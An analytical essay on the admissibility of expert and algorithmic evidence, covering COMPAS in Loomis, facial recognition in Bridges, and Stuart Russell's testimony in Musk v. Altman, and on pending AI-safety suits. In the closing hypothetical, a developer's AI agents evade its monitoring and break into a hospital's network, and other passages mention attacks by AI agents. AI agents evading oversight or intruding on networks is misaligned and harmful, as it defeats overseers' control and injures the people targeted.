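Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint another, and in most civil cases the parties share the cost. Few judges do this. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert, and many of those had done so only once. Judges said few cases needed a court-appointed expert and they preferred to let the parties present the evidence. They also had trouble finding suitable experts, arranging payment, and realizing early enough that they needed help.

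When judges appointed an expert, the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal, and in AI safety a judge would choose from the same small pool as everyone else. Court-appointed experts can also have conflicts of interest. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to review the evidence that silicone breast implants caused disease. One of them turned out to have had financial dealings with a manufacturer while he served, but the judge refused to throw out the panel's report.

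### A secret risk score

Courts have more experience with algorithms that assess people than with evaluators of algorithms. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges related to a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it.

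In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores, as long as a score did not decide the sentence. It also required each score to come with written warnings that the formula was secret, that the score described groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that it was not designed for sentencing, and that some studies had raised concerns that it rated minority offenders too harshly.

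The best known of those studies had come out two months earlier. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

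Both sets of figures were right. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who did not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17%. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program that passes Northpointe's test will generally fail ProPublica's.

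The Wisconsin court cited ProPublica's analysis but did not decide whether ProPublica or Northpointe was right. It had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful with the score but not how much to discount it. Students in the coin-jar experiment got that adjustment wrong.

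An English court was less tolerant of secrecy. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on a police force's use of facial recognition in public places. The software's manufacturer would not reveal details that outsiders needed to test it for bias. The judges thought this might be understandable commercially, but held that the police had broken their legal duty to consider equality because they had never checked the software for racial or sexual bias, either themselves or through an independent body. The ruling did not depend on proof that the software was biased. The missing evidence therefore counted against the police, whereas in Wisconsin it had counted against the defendant, partly because British public bodies have an equality duty that Loomis could not invoke.

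### What the judge allowed in Musk v. Altman

The fullest recent ruling on AI safety testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but said his opinions were personal views without enough scientific support. Its lawyer particularly objected to an estimate that the risk to humanity was 1% to 3% a year, or between 10% and 26% over ten years. The lawyer said the estimate might make jurors afraid for their own families.

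Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on this in March. The table lists the decisions most relevant to evaluators from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

| Evidence | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russell on AI's power and its risks | Allowed | Relevant to Musk's case |
| Russell on the incentives to build AI despite the risks | Allowed | His experience, and evidence of huge investment |
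| Russell on potentially catastrophic risk | Excluded | Relied on other people's probabilities; danger of unfair prejudice |
| Two state attorneys general's decisions not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring | Excluded | Nobody from their offices to cross-examine |
| A law firm's findings on Altman's 2023 dismissal | Excluded | Would need a separate trial about the investigation |
| A former OpenAI executive's posts about why he left | Excluded | Hearsay |
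| Musk's involvement in a rival AI company | Allowed | His credibility and financial incentives were in dispute |

Gonzalez Rogers did not exclude anyone for bias. She counted Russell's founding role in an association for safe and ethical AI towards his expertise, though a critic might have seen it as a sign that he was committed to one side. She objected to his fourth opinion because an expert can't simply pass on other people's numbers, and Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt as his own the extinction probabilities he cited.

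Hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, was a bigger obstacle than partiality. The order kept even two attorneys general's written conclusions from the jury. It also barred OpenAI's witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an "independent investigation". A court could likewise bar a developer from telling a jury that its evaluator is independent.

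On 30 April the two sides argued over what remained of Russell's testimony. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer thought the judge had barred only numerical estimates of extinction, and had prepared a slide that mentioned catastrophe. The judge told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe at all. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", she said. When the lawyer called it ironic that OpenAI wanted to keep the risk from the jury, she replied that it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology.

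Russell testified the following Monday about cyberattacks, misaligned systems and the race to build advanced AI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* observed that this testimony did not show OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. Courtroom notes in techyes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026) record that OpenAI's lawyer had Russell's mention of Claude Mythos struck as outside the scope of his testimony, without anyone discussing whether tests of Mythos were sound.

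The jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May (Tabios, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the result let people loot charities if they kept it quiet for a few years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His complaint suggests that the outcome depended on whether he had sued in time, so the verdict is weak evidence of what jurors thought of Russell.

### The suits still waiting for a ruling

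As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a third-party evaluation of an AI model's risks is admissible or how much weight it deserves. The cases most likely to produce such a ruling are at an early stage.

Many court cases over AI concern harm to individuals. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman asked a court in April for an emergency order to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT, which she said had fed the delusions that led him to stalk her (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026)). Dozens of private suits against OpenAI were under way by October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The main question in these cases is usually what a chatbot said to one person. Conversation logs are better evidence of that than an evaluator's general test of the model, though a test might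 help show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

Several states have asked courts for orders that would give evaluators a larger role. Florida sued OpenAI in June, relying partly on a study that found AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). In September it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the motion cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed such an order. Eight more states sued in October, and some want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT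 safety risks* (2026)). If a judge granted those limits, someone would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and both sides would probably call evaluators as witnesses.

In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and also claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits point to documented attacks by AI systems and to the companies' own warnings (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,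 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

Quoting executives makes legal sense because the hearsay rule generally does not bar using people's own words against them. The nonprofits may therefore be able to use these statements without calling an expert. The statements also run against the companies' commercial interest, which makes them harder to dismiss as an opponent's exaggeration. But Amodei's 25% has no better basis as a measurement than the probabilities that Gonzalez Rogers excluded. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic knew of a risk than of how large the risk is.

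Florida's courts follow *Daubert*, while California's have their own tests for experts, so one court could admit an evaluation that the other excludes. Neither court had ruled on these requests by mid-November. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's September filing. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI would not resume until it had more safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was under pressure from several sources that month.

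### How a redacted evaluation might fare

No judge has considered a redacted report from an embedded evaluator, so this analysis can only suggest how the rules would probably apply. Suppose a hospital sues a developer in federal court because the developer's AI agents broke into its network. Months earlier, an evaluator working inside the developer had reported that the agents could evade the developer's monitoring. The developer had removed the logs supporting that conclusion from the public version of the report, as Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence in November.

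The hospital could not use the report by itself to prove that the monitoring was weak, because the report is hearsay. It could use the report to show that someone had warned the company, but to prove that the warning was correct, it would need the evaluator's staff to testify. A government evaluator's findings would be easier to admit, because federal courts can admit the findings of a legally authorized government investigation without testimony from its author, unless the other side shows that the findings are untrustworthy. CAISI's findings might qualify, depending on whether its voluntary testing counts as such an investigation.

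The redactions would matter less in court than they do to the public. A developer's contract with its evaluator does not bind the court, and the judge could order the company to give the logs to the hospital's lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order. They could then check the evaluator's reasoning, which Cotra and Brinsa could not do with METR's estimate. The jury might also see the logs, even if reporters didn't.

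The redactions would be a greater problem for a developer that wanted to use the redacted report in its own favor. If the report had said that the monitoring was adequate, and the developer offered that conclusion while withholding the logs, the judge would have good reason to exclude it because the hospital could not test it. *Loomis* is a poor precedent for admitting the conclusion with a warning, since that case concerned sentencing, where the usual rules of evidence do not apply.

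With the logs available, a court would assess the evaluator's method under the *Daubert* factors. The evaluator did the work before the lawsuit, which counts in its favour under the 1995 ruling. If it had run the agents a hundred times and they had escaped the monitor in thirty of those runs, another expert could repeat the test. A broader statement that the company's safety culture was poor would be easier to challenge. A forecast of catastrophe would also be easier to challenge, and in a case about one hospital it would raise the same concern about prejudice that kept Russell's fourth opinion out.

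The jury would then weigh the evaluator's ties, and their effect would depend on which side had called the evaluator. If the hospital did, the developer would have little basis for arguing that the evaluator was too close to the developer, and would do better to ask about donors who fear AI. If the developer called the evaluator to defend the monitoring, the hospital's lawyer would ask who gave the evaluator free tokens, whether any of its staff had discussed jobs at the company, and who decides whether it gets to evaluate the next model.
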